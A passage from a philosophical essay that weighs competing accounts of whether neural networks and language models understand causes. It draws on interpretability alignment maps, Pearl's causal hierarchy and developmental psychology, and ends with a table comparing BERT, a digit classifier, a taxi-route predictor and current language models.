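This is an account of computation. It becomes an account of understanding only if we add that understanding a task consists in carrying out an algorithm with the right structure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that a complex system can have several useful descriptions, and that the best one depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. This is a reason to doubt that there is always one right structure.

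The theorem by Sutter and colleagues raises a more serious problem, because it implies that a flexible enough alignment map can match almost any successful network to any algorithm for its task. Geiger and colleagues discuss a simple example, a circuit that computes whether the shapes match and stores the result. The circuit computes its final answer directly from all four pictures, so changing the stored result doesn't affect the answer. A researcher can still make this circuit match the three-step algorithm by rewriting part of it during each intervention.

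Geiger and colleagues do not rule out such matches by definition, but they argue that a useful match should also predict how the system will behave in new cases. If a child solves the task by the three-step algorithm, she should also be able to solve it when up and down arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell the arrows apart. This brings the account closer to the ability account, since success on new cases helps determine which internal descriptions are worth accepting.

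### Pearl on fitting data

Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, recalls that Pearl, his co-author on a 2018 book about causation, held at the time that machine learning had not progressed beyond association. On this view, a better fit to the data improves predictions but never reveals the effects of interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem is the best argument for this view.

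By 2023, Pearl had changed his mind about language models. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes him as accepting that the restriction no longer holds when the data are text, because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths". He argued that a chess program can learn which moves tend to win, but can't infer anything about a move it has never tried or work out the effect of combining two interventions. This limit applies to a program that only records how each move turned out, but not to every system that learns from interventions. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained on records of experiments found influences that those records did not contain.

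The 2018 view has a gap even for purely observational data. The theorem is about what the data can establish, not what the model has learned. A network might arrive at the true causal structure because its design happens to favour it, much as a person might guess correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether a lucky guess could give understanding. Beisbart thinks that understanding why something happens plausibly requires a justified explanation. According to him, Alison Hills requires a correct belief and the ability to reason with it, but not knowledge. Pearl's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a model's causal answers are justified than to conclude that the model lacks the right structure.

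### Acting, and grasping that something is a cause

Other accounts start from how humans come to understand causes. Goddu and Gopnik's *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* describes how children first learn to control their own bodies, then to change their surroundings in targeted ways, and eventually to imagine other pasts and futures. The strictest view one could base on this is that a system that has never acted can't understand causes at all.

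Acting is not sufficient, however. Woodward describes experiments in which apes and monkeys used sticks to push food out of a transparent tube. They sometimes succeeded, but they also chose sticks that were too short when a long enough one was available. He suggests that an animal may learn what its own actions do without recognising that the same relationship holds when others act, or when nobody acts. In an example he takes from the psychologists Tomasello and Call, an ape sees the wind shake a branch until fruit falls. If the ape understood the cause, it could shake the branch itself, but Tomasello and Call would be astonished to see it do so unless it had already learned this from its own movements.

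Acting does not seem necessary for causal understanding either. Astronomers understand why eclipses happen without having moved the moon. Woodward's theory allows for this because it concerns what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out. He also accepts that people learn about causes by watching and by being taught. Unlike the ape, a language model trained on text learns first from descriptions of what people did and what happened in nature, and acts only later, if its developers connect it to tools.

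A further requirement is that the system grasp what a cause is, not just behave as though it did. Boge argues that networks have only stand-ins for concepts, which serve many of the functions that concepts serve for people but sometimes fail in ways that show they are not concepts. He adds that conscious experience may sometimes contribute to human reasoning, as when someone draws conclusions from a mental image of a triangle that she could not fully put into words. He sees little evidence that current systems are conscious.

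Researchers can test part of this by looking for the characteristic failures. The part about consciousness is much harder to test, and it would exclude even a model that reasoned as reliably as a person. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, argue that grasping is not a reasonable condition even for ideal understanding.

### Human shortcuts and partial understanding

A common reply to all these doubts is that people also rely on shortcuts and shallow causal models. Beckmann and Queloz accept the comparison up to a point. They describe language models as running good and bad mechanisms side by side. When an earlier version of Claude added 36 and 59, one mechanism put the sum at around 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. People also combine rough estimates with exact rules. But Beckmann and Queloz think people have a distinctive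 ability to notice when a rule of thumb is misleading, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases.

The reply shows that using some shortcuts doesn't rule out understanding, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model understands. A doctor who diagnosed infection from fever alone, and thought that lowering the fever cured the infection, would also misunderstand the disease.

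Understanding may instead be partial and local. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines it relative to a set of weighted questions, including natural rewordings so that a system can't pass by learning particular phrases. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) ties different kinds of understanding to different what-if questions. For instance, a driver may know how a car will behave on ice without knowing how it would behave with different brakes. On such a view, the model that predicts infection from contact understands a little about infection but nothing about fever medicine.

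Almost any system counts as understanding something if the examiner chooses the questions after seeing its results. The network trained on matching colours would count as understanding the labels perfectly if no question involved a recoloured digit. The examiner therefore has to choose the questions before seeing the results, and include the changes that matter for the task.

### Four cases

Applying the accounts requires specifying what each model is supposed to understand. For the 2021 BERT model, it is how the words in two sentences determine whether one entails the other. For the digit classifier, it is how the digits' shapes determine the label, assuming that they do. For the taxi-route predictor, it is how turns change a car's position in Manhattan. For a current language model, it is how causes produce effects in the systems it answers questions about.

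| Model | Answers what-if questions | Has and uses the right structure | Gets beyond association (Pearl's 2018 view) | Acts, or grasps causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2021) | Partly, on unfamiliar sentence pairs | Partly, for some steps and examples | No | No |
| Digit classifier, matching colours | No, it follows colour | No, its answers rule this out | No | No |
| Taxi predictor, shortest routes | Poorly, detours defeat it | Unknown | No | No |
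| Taxi predictor, random walks | Mostly, it copes with detours | Probably, it contains an accurate map | Arguably | No |
| Current language model | Often, but unevenly | Unknown for causal questions | No, though his 2023 view allows it | Can act; grasping disputed |

The taxi predictor has two rows because its training data made so much difference. The random walks also complicate Pearl's distinction. Someone who picks turns at random is in effect running an experiment, so the records show where each turn leads and not only which turns a good navigator would choose. Both versions have a "no" in the last column because they learned only from records, not from the results of their own turns.

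Some entries could change with new evidence. Nobody has shown whether the network trained on shortest routes contains a good map that it fails to use. The digit classifier's entries depend on how it was trained. Networks trained with one digit in ten in a random colour made few errors on edited images, so they would do well on the ability account, but their structure would still be unknown.

Experiments could not settle some other disagreements. Two people can accept every result about BERT and still disagree about whether a match on some steps and some examples is enough for understanding. Hills's account also requires the ability to explain something in one's own words, which BERT would lack however well it classified sentences, because it outputs only one of three labels. The last two columns also fit BERT's task badly, since a fixed rule determines the labels and there is no hidden causal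 process to discover.

Both kinds of disagreement apply to current language models. Suppose researchers found the part of a model's state that represents a causal link, and showed that the model used it correctly across many unfamiliar questions. The ability account and the structural account would then both support the conclusion that the model understood those cases. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience could accept all these findings and still deny that the model understood.
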